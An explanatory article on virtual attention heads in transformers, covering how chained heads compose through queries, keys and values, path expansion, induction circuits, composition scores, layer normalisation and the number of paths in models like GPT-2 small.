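# Virtual attention heads: what chained attention heads compute, how many there are, and how much they matter

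## What does one attention head do, and how can a later head use its output?

A virtual attention head is two or more attention heads in a transformer, treated as one. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models, and their attention heads carry information from one place in a text to another. When a later head carries further what an earlier head delivered, the two moves combine into one longer move, which has much of the structure of an ordinary head. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. The paper came from Anthropic and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover from a trained network's weights the algorithm it runs.

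### From text to logits

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of typically about 50,000 entries. It then looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix, W_E. This embedding is the starting value of a running vector, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector at a position is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added there. This vector may have anywhere from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

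After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

Standard transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. Each attention layer consists of several heads running in parallel. Textbooks usually describe the heads' results as joined end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting that matrix into one block per head gives the same answer, with each head adding its own contribution to the stream independently of the others. This makes it reasonable to study heads one at a time.

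Because the residual stream is a sum, what a head in layer 1 adds is still there for a head in layer 4 to read, unless a layer in between cancels it. A head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, a small fraction of the stream's width, so two heads can easily use separate parts of the stream and never interact.

### Where to read and what to move

At each position a head does three things. It multiplies every available vector x_j by a value matrix W_V, takes a weighted average of the results, and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. The weights come from the attention pattern A, a square table in which row i lists how much position i takes from each earlier position and from itself. Each row sums to 1. Written out for a single position, the head's output is

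h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

Elhage and colleagues write the same thing for all positions at once:

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x

Here x is the whole residual stream, an array with one vector per position, and ⊗ joins two matrices that act on different sides of that array. A mixes vectors across positions without mixing the components within each vector. W_OV, the OV matrix, acts on each vector separately and determines which part of the source's content the head reads and how it writes that content to the destination. For example, in a head that always attends one token back, A has its large entries just below the diagonal, but A doesn't determine whether the head copies the previous token's identity or only, say, its grammatical number.

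The pattern has a matrix of its own behind it. Each position's vector yields a query and a key, and the score between two positions is the dot product of one's query with the other's key. Merging the query and key matrices into a single QK matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, gives

A = softmax(xᵀ W_QK x),

with a mask that stops any position from attending to later ones. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, also print the division by the square root of the head's width that real models apply before the softmax. They write vectors as rows, too, which reverses the order of every matrix product. In the column notation used here, the rightmost matrix acts first.

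So where a head reads and what it moves are separate. The destination token influences how much attention each source receives, but once the weights are set, what arrives from a source depends on that source alone. This separation can cause errors. Elhage and colleagues trained models with a single attention layer and found heads that used an earlier "keep" to raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A head that does this must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it cannot make the moved content depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at". They saw such errors often.

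### Three entrances for an earlier head's output

A later head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so an earlier head's output can affect any of the three. Elhage and colleagues call these cases Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same categories.

Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, illustrates Q-, K- and V-composition with the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in". At the final "in", an earlier component has recorded that "located" came just before and that a place name should therefore come next. If this information shapes the query at "in", and so where the head attends, that is Q-composition. At "Tower", an earlier component has marked the token as the end of a proper noun. If that mark enters through the key and makes later positions attend to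 "Tower", that is K-composition. If the residual stream at "Tower" already holds the information "is in Paris" and a head moves it to "in", that is V-composition.

These are teaching examples, and Nanda uses "component" for MLP layers as well as heads. If an MLP layer supplied "is in Paris", the head that moves this information is still composing through its values, but there is no virtual attention head, because that requires two heads. Every layer's input contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so in a trivial sense every component composes with all earlier ones. Nanda reserves "composition" for cases where the earlier output makes up a significant part of what the later component reads.

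### The induction head, which is not a virtual head

In the best-known case of two heads working together, one is an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" has occurred in a text and "Harry" appears again, the induction head raises the logit of "Potter". This pair of heads is easy to mistake for a virtual head.

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At the first "Potter", the previous-token head attends one position back and adds to the stream a vector that encodes "the preceding token was Harry". At the second "Harry", much later in the text, the induction head forms a query that matches this vector. The vector is now part of the key at "Potter", so the induction head attends there. It then reads the token at that position, "Potter", and raises the logit of "Potter" at the second "Harry". Elhage and colleagues observe that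 when there is no earlier "Harry", the head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing.

Of the two heads, only the induction head moved information to the second "Harry". It moved the identity of "Potter", which the embedding had put at the "Potter" position before any head ran. The previous-token head's output stayed at the "Potter" position and changed where the induction head attended, which is K-composition. The two heads also have a V-composed term, which would carry the identity of "Harry" from its first occurrence to "Potter" and then to the second "Harry", but this would do little to predict "Potter".

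In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave each head a trainable number that blends each token's key with the key of the token before it. This gives a single head roughly what the previous-token head would otherwise have provided. Ordinary one-layer models never show the abrupt improvement in in-context learning (better prediction of tokens late in a text than of early ones) that deeper models show early in training. With this change alone, one-layer models showed it too, and models with two or more layers reached it sooner. Olsson and colleagues caution that the experiment identifies a minimal mechanism, and that large models may do more.

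Induction can also work by having the later head use the earlier head's output in its query. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes this version alongside the usual one. A duplicate-token head at the second "Harry" attends to the first and copies its position. A later head uses that position in its query to attend to the token after the first "Harry", which is "Potter". This requires the residual stream to hold absolute positions. The 2021 models kept positional information out of the stream and added it only when computing queries and keys, so they could not do induction this way.

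### Why only V-composition gives another head

Anything that enters a head through a query or a key passes through the softmax, which is not linear. If a head's scores for two positions are 2 and 0, it gives the first position about 88% of its attention. If an earlier head's contribution raises the first score to 4, that share rises to about 98%, and the second position's share falls by the same amount. The earlier head's effect therefore depends on every other score in the row, so no fixed map from source content to destination content can describe it.

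A head applies no softmax to the values it moves, so if its attention pattern on a given text is held fixed, the head is a linear map, and doubling its input doubles its output. Feeding one such map into another gives a map of the same form, which Elhage and colleagues describe as "Composing movement of information with movement of information gives movement of information". The combined map's attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices.

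Attention scores, before the softmax, can also be multiplied out into paths. Each term in this expansion gives a score for a pair of positions, whereas a head, real or virtual, delivers a vector to a position. The term combines one pattern for what earlier heads moved on the query side, another for the key side, and a matrix that compares the two sides. For the simplest induction head, the term is Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W. The identity matrix Id means that nothing moved on the query side, A_prev is the previous-token pattern on the key side, and W gives a high score when the two tokens are the same.

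### Ablation

Much of the evidence about heads comes from ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output, running the model, and seeing how its behaviour changes. Nanda distinguishes the methods by what replaces the output. Zero ablation uses zeros, which can harm the model's performance just because later layers rely on the output as a near-constant offset. Mean ablation uses the component's average output, though that average may be a value that never occurs when the model runs normally. Resampling uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen text.

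Olsson and colleagues removed heads at test time and found that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the familiar token-level induction heads from others that copy whole words or concepts. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase passages that they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

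The method measures how much a model loses when one part is removed and the rest stays. If two heads do similar work, removing either may change little, as Olsson and colleagues caution about their own numbers. The method also can't isolate a virtual head, because deleting an earlier head's output removes its direct effect on the logits and its influence on later queries and keys, along with whatever later heads would have passed on. The virtual head has no output of its own to delete, since it exists only as a term in the multiplied-out equations.

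### What the 2021 analysis set aside

This algebra describes a simplified transformer. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models with at most two layers, and they call the omission of MLP layers a major weakness of their work. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Each has a non-linear function between its input and output matrices, so the chain of matrix multiplications can't continue through it.

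They also leave out biases, the constant vectors that many layers add to their results. This matters little because a model with one extra dimension that always equals 1 can hold the biases in its ordinary weights.

Layer normalisation is harder to handle. Before a layer reads the stream, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and offset. Everything except the division is a fixed operation that one can merge into the neighbouring weights, but the divisor changes with the input. Nanda describes a common remedy, which is to record the divisors on a given text and treat them as constants. Ferrando and colleagues note that the whole step then reduces to a matrix and an offset. In the expanded equations, the division rescales every path that runs through that layer. Elhage and colleagues accept that paths through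 different sets of layers are then no longer easy to compare in size, so one cannot simply rank virtual heads that run through different sets of layers.

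## Why does the product of two heads act like a single head?

An attention-only transformer with two layers is the smallest model that can contain a virtual head. Leaving out biases and layer normalisation, the model embeds the tokens, adds the outputs of the first-layer heads, adds the outputs of the second-layer heads, and converts the result to logits. Each step is one factor in a product, with the last step on the left:

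T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ A2 ⊗ W_OV2) · (Id + Σ A1 ⊗ W_OV1) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Id is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. At the start of each of the two middle brackets, it represents the residual stream, which carries its contents past each layer. The left sum is over the second-layer heads, and the right sum is over the first-layer heads.

### Multiplying out the layers

Elhage and colleagues multiply out this product and call the method path expansion. It needs only one rule. Matrices that act across positions multiply with each other, and so do matrices that act on the vector at each position, so (A ⊗ W) · (B ⊗ V) = (A·B) ⊗ (W·V). Applied to all four factors, the rule gives

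```
T =  Id ⊗ (W_U·W_E)
   + Σ A1 ⊗ (W_U·W_OV1·W_E)
   + Σ A2 ⊗ (W_U·W_OV2·W_E)
   + Σ Σ (A2·A1) ⊗ (W_U·W_OV2·W_OV1·W_E)
```

Each term is a route from the tokens to the logits. The top line is the direct path, which skips both layers. It moves no information between positions, so it can only use the current token to predict the next one, as when "Barack" makes "Obama" likely. The two middle lines have one term for each head acting alone. The bottom line has one term for each pair of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. These terms are the virtual attention heads. They are unrelated to the extra query projections that have a similar name in *Virtual Head Attention* (2026).

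At position i, the virtual head h2∘h1 contributes

Σ_k Σ_j A2_ik A1_kj W_OV2 W_OV1 x_j

to the stream. Head h1 takes content from position j to position k, and h2 takes it on from k to i. Summing over k adds up all the possible stopovers, and the total is the single number (A2·A1)_ij. The stopovers then drop out of the formula, which leaves one pattern and one OV matrix, as for an ordinary head.

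Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas published the same decomposition in *Attention is not all you need* in March 2021, nine months before the Anthropic paper, which acknowledges it. Their version covers any number of layers. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the heads or skips the layer, and they treat skipping as a head number 0, whose pattern and weight matrix are both the identity. They used the decomposition to prove that attention alone makes tokens indistinguishable in deep networks, whereas Elhage and colleagues wanted it for reading algorithms out of weights. The proof also shows why biases complicate the decomposition so little. A vector that is the same at every position passes through any attention pattern unchanged, because the weights in each row sum to 1. All the biases therefore collect into one constant term, however many layers the network has.

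*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) derives the last line by starting from the input to h2, which is the embedding plus the outputs of all first-layer heads. Because W_OV2 is linear, it acts on each part of this sum separately, giving one term for the embedding and one for each first-layer head. The paper stores positions as columns, so it writes the same quantity as W_OV2 W_OV1 X A1ᵀ A2ᵀ, with the attention patterns transposed and on the right.

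### Freezing the attention patterns

The expansion looks linear, but each A in it comes from a softmax, which is nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues handle this with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern. The second run uses the recorded patterns instead of computing them from queries and keys. The logits are the same in both runs, but with the patterns frozen they are a linear function of the tokens, so each path adds a separate contribution to them.

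The result holds only for that text, because the attention patterns change with the input while the OV matrices stay the same. Dong and colleagues make the same distinction in their theorem, between the product of patterns along a path and the product of weight matrices. The frozen model is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed a word, since the new word would also change where heads attend.

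Freezing the attention patterns also hides how they were formed. When an induction head predicts "Potter" after a second "Harry", the expansion assigns the prediction to that head's single-head term. The previous-token head doesn't appear in that term, even though the induction head would have attended somewhere else without it. Its influence is contained in A2, which freezing treats as a table of fixed numbers.

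O'Neill (2025), in *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor*, restates the decomposition in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how maps combine. In this formulation, a virtual head of any order is a repeated composition. Grouping does not matter, so composing h3 with h2∘h1 gives the same result as composing h3∘h2 with h1. The treatment makes the frozen picture more formal, but it covers only the linear parts of attention, not the softmax or layer normalisation, and doesn't explain where that picture fails.

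### The combined pattern

The table A2·A1 has the properties of an attention pattern. Its entries are never negative, because they are sums of products of non-negative numbers. Its rows each sum to 1, because row i is a weighted average of the rows of A1, with weights from row i of A2, and the rows of A1 each sum to 1. Its entry in row i and column j is zero whenever j comes after i, because content that travels from j to k to i can't move to an earlier position at either step.

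Suppose that h1 and h2 each put 0.9 of their attention on the previous token and 0.1 on the present one. For a text of four tokens the tables are

```
A1 = A2                      A2·A1

1     0     0     0          1     0     0     0
0.9   0.1   0     0          0.99  0.01  0     0
0     0.9   0.1   0          0.81  0.18  0.01  0
0     0     0.9   0.1        0     0.81  0.18  0.01
```

In the bottom row, the virtual head puts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its attention two tokens back, because both heads have to attend one token back to get there. It puts 0.18 on the previous token, because either head can attend one token back while the other attends to its own position, and each case contributes 0.09. The remaining 0.01 stays on the present token. The top two rows look different only because there aren't two earlier tokens to attend to. So two heads that attend mainly one token back make a virtual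 head that attends mainly two tokens back, though slightly less sharply than either of them (0.81 compared with 0.9).

Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but did not see heads that attend two tokens back. They suggested that virtual heads might already provide any useful information from the token two back. However, *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes a real head of this kind in the first layer of a small two-layer attention-only model. From positional information alone, the head would put about 0.59 of its attention two tokens back, 0.28 on the previous token and 0.10 three back. The token embeddings spread this attention out, so the head takes something like a weighted average over the last five tokens. Elhage and colleagues also mention two-layer models with a head that attends a little further back than the previous token,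 which presumably lets induction heads match longer stretches of text. Models can evidently learn to attend further back with a single head, so the rarity of such heads is weak evidence that virtual heads perform the same function.

### The combined OV matrix

The pattern of a virtual head can never be zero everywhere, because its rows sum to 1. Whether the virtual head carries anything depends on the OV side. Take a residual stream with three dimensions and heads with a single dimension each, so that each head reads one direction and writes one direction. Let h1 read dimension 1 and write to dimension 2, and let h2 read dimension 2 and write to dimension 3:

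```
W_OV2         W_OV1         W_OV2·W_OV1

0  0  0       0  0  0       0  0  0
0  0  0   ·   1  0  0   =   0  0  0
0  1  0       0  0  0       1  0  0
```

The product reads dimension 1 and writes to dimension 3 at full strength. If h2 read dimension 1 instead, its matrix would have its 1 in the bottom left corner, and the product would be zero. Head h2 would still move information, but none that h1 had written. In an intermediate case, where h2 reads a direction made up of 0.6 of dimension 1 and 0.8 of dimension 2, the entry in the product is 0.8.

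In real heads, the same comparison happens across many directions at once. The full product is W_O2 · (W_V2·W_O1) · W_V1. The bracketed part is a small square matrix, with one row and one column for each dimension of a head, and it determines how much of what h1 writes gets into h2.

To put a single number on this, Elhage and colleagues divide the size of the product by the sizes of its factors:

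‖W_OV2·W_OV1‖ / (‖W_OV2‖ · ‖W_OV1‖)

The size here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This composition score is 1, 0 and 0.8 in the three small cases above, but it is harder to interpret for wider heads. Suppose that h1 writes 64 perpendicular directions and h2 reads exactly those 64, all with equal strength. The heads match perfectly, but the score is only 8 / (8 × 8) = 0.125, because each norm is the square root of 64. A pair of heads that share one dominant direction can score far higher.

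Yamagiwa and colleagues object to the score on these grounds, and also because it can change when the weights are rewritten in an equivalent form. Their alternative, the projection kernel, compares only the set of directions that h1 can write with the set that h2 can read, ignoring how strongly the heads use each direction. They computed both measures for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Across all pairs of heads, the two measures ranked output-to-value connections similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.866. Among the pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlation fell to 0.186, so the choice of measure has a large effect on which virtual heads look strongest. Both measures also use only the weights, so a pair can score highly even if it moves little information on any actual text.

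### A bound on the rank, and copies of copies

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A head projects what it reads down to its own dimension before writing it back to the residual stream, so the rank of its OV matrix is at most the head dimension. A product can't have a higher rank than any of its factors, so this limit also holds for a virtual head made of any number of heads. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64, so W_OV2·W_OV1 has 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64. Multiplying by W_U and W_E turns it into a token-by-token table with about 2.5 billion entries, whose rank is still at most 64. The actual rank can be much lower. For example, the rank of W_OV2·W_OV1 is 1 if h2 reads only one of the directions that h1 writes.

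Because of the low rank, the non-zero eigenvalues of the enormous table are also those of a 64 by 64 matrix, so Elhage and colleagues advise keeping such products in factored form. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. A negative eigenvalue reverses the vector.) They use eigenvalues to detect copying, in which attending to a token raises that token's own logit. If the eigenvalues of W_U·W_OV·W_E are mostly positive, the head copies, at least on average. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models showed significant copying.

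Two copying heads in a row do not always make a copying virtual head. Suppose the embedding stores a token's identity in dimension 1 and the unembedding reads it from dimension 2. A head that reads dimension 1 and writes to dimension 2 is then a perfect copier. Chaining two of these heads gives zero, because the later head reads dimension 1 and the earlier one wrote to dimension 2. Something like this could happen in real models. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings share some dimensions of the stream, but each also uses some that the other does not.

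Even when both heads work in the same dimensions, the sign can flip:

```
 1  0       1  3        1   3
-3  1   ·   0  1   =   -3  -8
```

Each matrix on the left passes the copying test because both of its eigenvalues are 1, but the eigenvalues of the product are both negative, about −0.15 and −6.85. If the two matrices on the left were the OV matrices of two heads, with tokens embedded and unembedded along the two dimensions, the virtual head would on average lower the logits of the tokens it attended to. Labels for the separate heads are therefore not enough to tell what a virtual head does, and one has to compute the product.

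### A pattern without queries and keys

An ordinary head compares the destination i directly with each source j through its QK matrix. A virtual head has no QK matrix, so i is never compared directly with j. Instead, head h2 compares i with an intermediate position k, and head h1 compares k with j. This restricts which attention patterns are possible. If h2 makes two different positions attend entirely to the same position k, both have the same row in A2·A1, namely row k of A1, even if one token is a verb and the other a comma. An ordinary head could make those two positions attend to different sources.

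Both comparisons also depend on the text, and they are not independent of each other. Head h2 computes its queries and keys from a stream that already contains h1's output. A change in what h1 writes can therefore alter the virtual head both through its OV matrix and through A2, by shifting h2's attention. In that case the two heads compose both through values and through queries or keys, but the frozen formula shows only the movement through values.

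A virtual head has no parameters of its own, so neither training nor an experimenter can adjust it separately. In a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, every first-layer head is part of 12 virtual heads. Changing W_OV1 to improve one of them also changes the other 11 and the single-head term of h1. Dong and colleagues make the same point about their paths, which share heads even though the formula lists them as separate terms. The number of terms grows much faster with depth than the number of matrices that make them up.

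### Layer normalisation between the heads

Of the steps in layer normalisation, only the division by a number that varies with the input resists merging into the weights. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) writes this scaling as LN(X) = D·X. D is a diagonal matrix with one entry for each position, equal to 1 divided by the length of the vector there. Each entry multiplies a whole vector, so it makes no difference whether the scaling comes before or after an OV matrix. It does make a difference whether the scaling comes before or after an attention pattern, because the pattern mixes positions that have different scales. With D1 for the scales in front of the first layer and D2 for those in front of the second, the pattern of the virtual head becomes

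A2 · D2 · A1 · D1

D1 causes little trouble because we can treat the rescaled vectors as the input, as we would for a single head. But D2 sits between the two attention patterns and can't be moved out.

In the four-token example, suppose the vector at the third position is twice as long as the vector at the fourth, so their entries in D2 are 0.5 and 1. The fourth row of the pattern then changes from 0, 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 to 0, 0.405, 0.135 and 0.01. Its total weight falls from 1 to 0.55.

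The proportions also change, with the token two back falling from 4.5 to 3 times the weight of the previous token. Since D2 depends on the whole vector at each position, anything else that writes a large vector to an intermediate position weakens every virtual head that passes through it.

Dong and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation plays no role in their result, but they model it as scaling each feature by the same amount at every position. That scale merges into the weight matrices and doesn't change the attention patterns. Their argument doesn't cover layer normalisation that uses a separate scale for each position.

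*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) notes that one can't decompose a transformer well into paths without approximating its LayerNorm layers. The usual approximation, freezing D2, makes the formula exact again for the text on which D2 was recorded, though the rows still don't sum to 1. Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, instead removed the layers from every GPT-2 model, which raised cross-entropy loss by only 0.03 for GPT-2 XL, the largest. With no scale between the patterns, the rows of A2·A1 sum to 1 again. However, the virtual heads in these modified models may not match those in the originals.

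### Routes through an MLP

In a standard transformer, an MLP layer comes between h1 and h2. The residual stream carries h1's output past the MLP, so the MLP doesn't block the virtual head. The MLP also reads h1's output and writes its own result, which h2 may then move, but this route through the MLP is not a virtual head.

The activation function inside the MLP makes it impossible to write the MLP as a matrix between W_OV2 and W_OV1. Suppose the activation function is the simplest common one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a neuron receives +1 from h1 and −1 from the token's embedding. The inputs sum to 0, so the neuron outputs 0. It would output 1 with the input from h1 alone and 0 with the input from the embedding alone. These separate outputs add up to 1, not 0, so no fixed share of the result can be attributed to h1.

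Virtual heads can still start or end at an MLP layer. A neuron's input before the activation function is a linear function of the stream, so Elhage and colleagues expand it into paths as they do the logits, with the MLP's input matrix in place of W_U. The output of an earlier MLP layer can also replace the embedding as the starting point. So in a full transformer, a virtual head may carry what one MLP layer computed at one position to another MLP layer at a later position.

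### Why a virtual head cannot do induction

Suppose that "Harry" is at position i, "Potter" at i+1, and "Harry" again at a later position j. A virtual head for induction might seem easy to build. Head h1 would copy "Potter" from i+1 back to i. Head h2 would then attend from j to i, which is simple because the tokens match, and pick up "Potter" there.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, write out the entry of the combined pattern that this would need:

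(A2·A1)_{j,i+1} = Σ_k A2_{j,k} A1_{k,i+1}, with k running from i+1 to j

The sum starts at i+1 because the causal mask sets A1_{i,i+1} to zero. The first "Harry" is at position i, before "Potter", so h1 can't move information from "Potter" to that position for the second head to read.

A chain can reach "Potter" only through position i+1 or a later one. For example, head h1 could attend from "Potter" to itself, and h2 from the second "Harry" to "Potter". But then h2 has to find the position after the first "Harry", which requires K-composition with a record of the preceding token, as in the ordinary induction circuit. Xu and colleagues add that this record takes up dimensions of the stream even when it doesn't help predict what follows "Potter".

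Their remedy lets each head blend each position's key and value with those of the previous position, using four learned numbers per head. A single head can then match on "Harry" and retrieve "Potter" in one step. They tested this on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. A standard one-layer transformer had trouble learning induction, while a one-layer model with the blended keys and values learned it perfectly, and much faster than a standard two-layer model.

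## How many virtual heads does a transformer contain, and what could they add?

A virtual head combines real heads from different layers, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's output. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, including 792 within a single layer. Each of the other 9,504 pairs makes one virtual head, with the head from the earlier layer acting first.

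### Counting the chains

In a model with L layers of H heads, a chain of order k passes through k different layers. There are C(L,k) = L! / (k!·(L−k)!) ways to choose the layers, and H heads to choose from in each, so the number of chains is

C(L,k) · H^k

For pairs in GPT-2 small, this gives 66 × 144 = 9,504, as before. Dong and colleagues give the same formula for attention networks in which a path can skip layers. If paths couldn't skip layers, each would pass through one head in every layer, leaving only the H^L longest chains.

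At each layer, a path can go through one of H heads or take the skip connection, so a model with L layers has (1+H)^L paths. This count includes the direct path and the paths through a single head.

| Layers × heads per layer | Real heads | Pairs | Triples | All paths | Mean order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 12 | 24 | 144 | 0 | 169 | 1.8 |
| 12 × 12 (GPT-2 small) | 144 | 9,504 | 380,160 | 2.3 × 10^13 | 11.1 |
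| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 507,904 | 163 million | 3.9 × 10^48 | 31.0 |
| 96 × 96 | 9,216 | 42 million | 126 billion | 5.4 × 10^190 | 95.0 |

The last row has 96 layers, the depth Elhage and colleagues give for GPT-3. The figures exclude routes through MLP layers, which would add many more paths but no virtual heads.

The number of real heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the layer count and the number of triples with its cube. Doubling GPT-2 small to 24 layers would double its heads to 288 and raise its pairs from 9,504 to 39,744. Because of this growth, Elhage and colleagues thought virtual heads might matter more in large models than in the small ones they studied.

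### Nearly all the chains are long

If every path counts equally, a path goes through L·H/(1+H) heads on average, because H of the 1+H options at each layer go through a head. For GPT-2 small, that is about 11 heads out of a possible 12. About 94% of its paths go through ten or more heads, and only about one in 2.5 billion goes through exactly two.

The totals don't measure how much virtual heads matter. A chain counts as one path even if its OV matrices multiply to zero, so that it carries nothing. The totals also depend only on the numbers of layers and heads, so GPT-2 small had as many virtual heads before training as after.

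Dong and colleagues compared the distribution of path lengths in several well-known models and tentatively suggested that models with overwhelmingly long paths may be less efficient, with GPT-3 as the extreme case. But almost any deep model with many heads per layer has mostly long paths by this measure, whatever it has learned. Their experiments on small trained models with six layers are more informative. They isolated the outputs of individual paths and found that short paths predicted well, while long ones did little better than guessing.

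A model can also leave most of its heads unused. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained transformers with 12 layers and one head per layer to follow chains of links, such as working out where Charlie lives from "Alice lives in Switzerland", "Bob lives with Alice" and "Charlie lives with Bob". Each model has 2^12 = 4,096 paths, but in the three models Muşat analyzed, only four of the twelve heads took part in the solution. If the other eight wrote nothing, 16 paths would remain. Even those 16 may not all contribute much, because the first of the four heads works by changing where later heads attend, as a previous-token head does for an induction head.

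### The same heads in every term

Each head in GPT-2 small can pair with any of the 12 heads in each of the other 11 layers, so it belongs to 132 virtual heads of order 2. It also belongs to 7,920 chains of three heads, and to about 1.8 trillion chains when every length is counted. Removing the head would remove all of these chains at once.

The extra terms have little freedom because they add no weights to the model. In GPT-2 small, each head's value and output matrices contain 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 weights, or about 14 million for all 144 heads. If the 9,504 pairs were separate heads with matrices of the same size, they would need about 934 million weights.

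A small case shows what this sharing rules out. Suppose that two early heads, a and b, write to the same single dimension of the residual stream with strengths 2 and 3, and that two later heads, c and d, read it with strengths 1 and 5. The four virtual heads then have these strengths:

```
            a writes 2    b writes 3
c reads 1        2             3
d reads 5       10            15
```

Any three of these numbers determine the fourth. Training can't remove d∘a and keep the other three, because it would have to set a's writing or d's reading to zero, and either change also removes another virtual head.

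With more dimensions, a and b can write to different directions, and c and d can each read only the ones they need. But GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, which is only enough for 12 heads to each write to 64 dimensions of their own, and the model has 144 heads. Many heads must therefore share directions or write to fewer than 64 dimensions, and some virtual heads may exist only because they were hard to avoid.

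The model computes the sum of these terms without computing each one separately. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) shows GPT-2's computation as a loop over layers with a loop over heads inside it. Each head runs once, and after 144 such steps the residual stream contains the sum of all 23 trillion attention paths, along with everything the MLP layers have added. Similarly, (1+12)^12 can be computed by repeatedly multiplying by 13, without writing out the expansion. This shortcut doesn't help researchers inspect the paths one by one, which is a practical problem for tools that trace them.

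### Looking further back

Elhage and colleagues thought that these combinations might give a model more ways to make useful predictions than its real heads alone. Their simplest suggestion was that two previous-token heads in a row could act like a head that attends two tokens back.

A construction in Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), *Transformers on Markov Data*, shows how far this idea can go. They study sequences in which the next symbol depends on the previous k symbols. One way to gather those symbols is to have k heads in a single layer, with the first looking one position back, the second two positions back, and so on. The alternative uses one head per layer and doubles the distance each time. After the first layer, each position holds its own symbol and the one before it. The second layer fetches the vector from two positions back, which already holds two symbols, so the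 position now holds four. Continuing with a jump of four positions in the third layer gives one path for each distance:

```
path            positions back
direct                0
h1                    1
h2                    2
h2∘h1                 3
h3                    4
h3∘h1                 5
h3∘h2                 6
h3∘h2∘h1              7
```

Three real heads and four virtual ones together reach each of the previous seven positions, while a single layer would need seven heads to do the same. In general, gathering the current symbol and the k before it takes ⌈log₂(k+1)⌉ layers of one head each. All (1+1)^3 = 8 paths in the three-layer example are useful, so in principle a model can use every term in its expansion.

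The construction needs wide vectors, because they must keep the gathered symbols separate. Rajaraman and colleagues' bound is 2k(S+1)+S dimensions for an alphabet of S symbols. That is manageable for a small alphabet, but for k = 7 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it is about 750,000 dimensions, far more than any real model has. A language model would have to compress what it gathers or drop most of it.

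It is also unclear whether trained models use this method. Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard three-layer transformers with one head per layer and got low test loss even when the next symbol depended on the previous eight. But they prove, under an assumption about the attention patterns, that an attention-only model with one head per layer needs at least four layers to match eight symbols. Chained heads alone therefore don't seem to explain the result, and in their theory layer normalisation is critical to making up the difference.

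### Real heads that look two tokens back

The 2021 suggestion depended on the models having no heads that look two tokens back, but the models' design allowed such heads. Elhage and colleagues explain in a footnote that if position embeddings are sinusoidal, shifting a position rotates its embedding, so a QK matrix can select any relative distance.

Researchers had already seen such heads in other models. In *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, Mareček and Rosa (2019) found that some heads in translation models for English, French and German attended to the "pre-previous" position. Their evidence is a visual inspection of ten sentences per language pair, and the heads were in encoders, which can also attend to later words. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports a wider range of distances in GPT models trained on artificial grammars, where different heads and layers depend on distance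 in different ways.

More recently, *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B for heads that give, on average, at least 10% of their attention to the token a fixed distance back. The search used 500 texts cut to 6,000 tokens each. All three models have such heads at distances below five. There were so many at distances of zero, one and two that the paper lists only the first three for each. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the heads that attend two tokens back is in the second layer.

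These models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position. In the heads that Cheng and colleagues identified, the queries or the keys (often both) are nearly the same for every token before the rotation. The score between positions i and j is then approximately

Σ_l A_l · cos(θ_l·(i−j) + φ_l)

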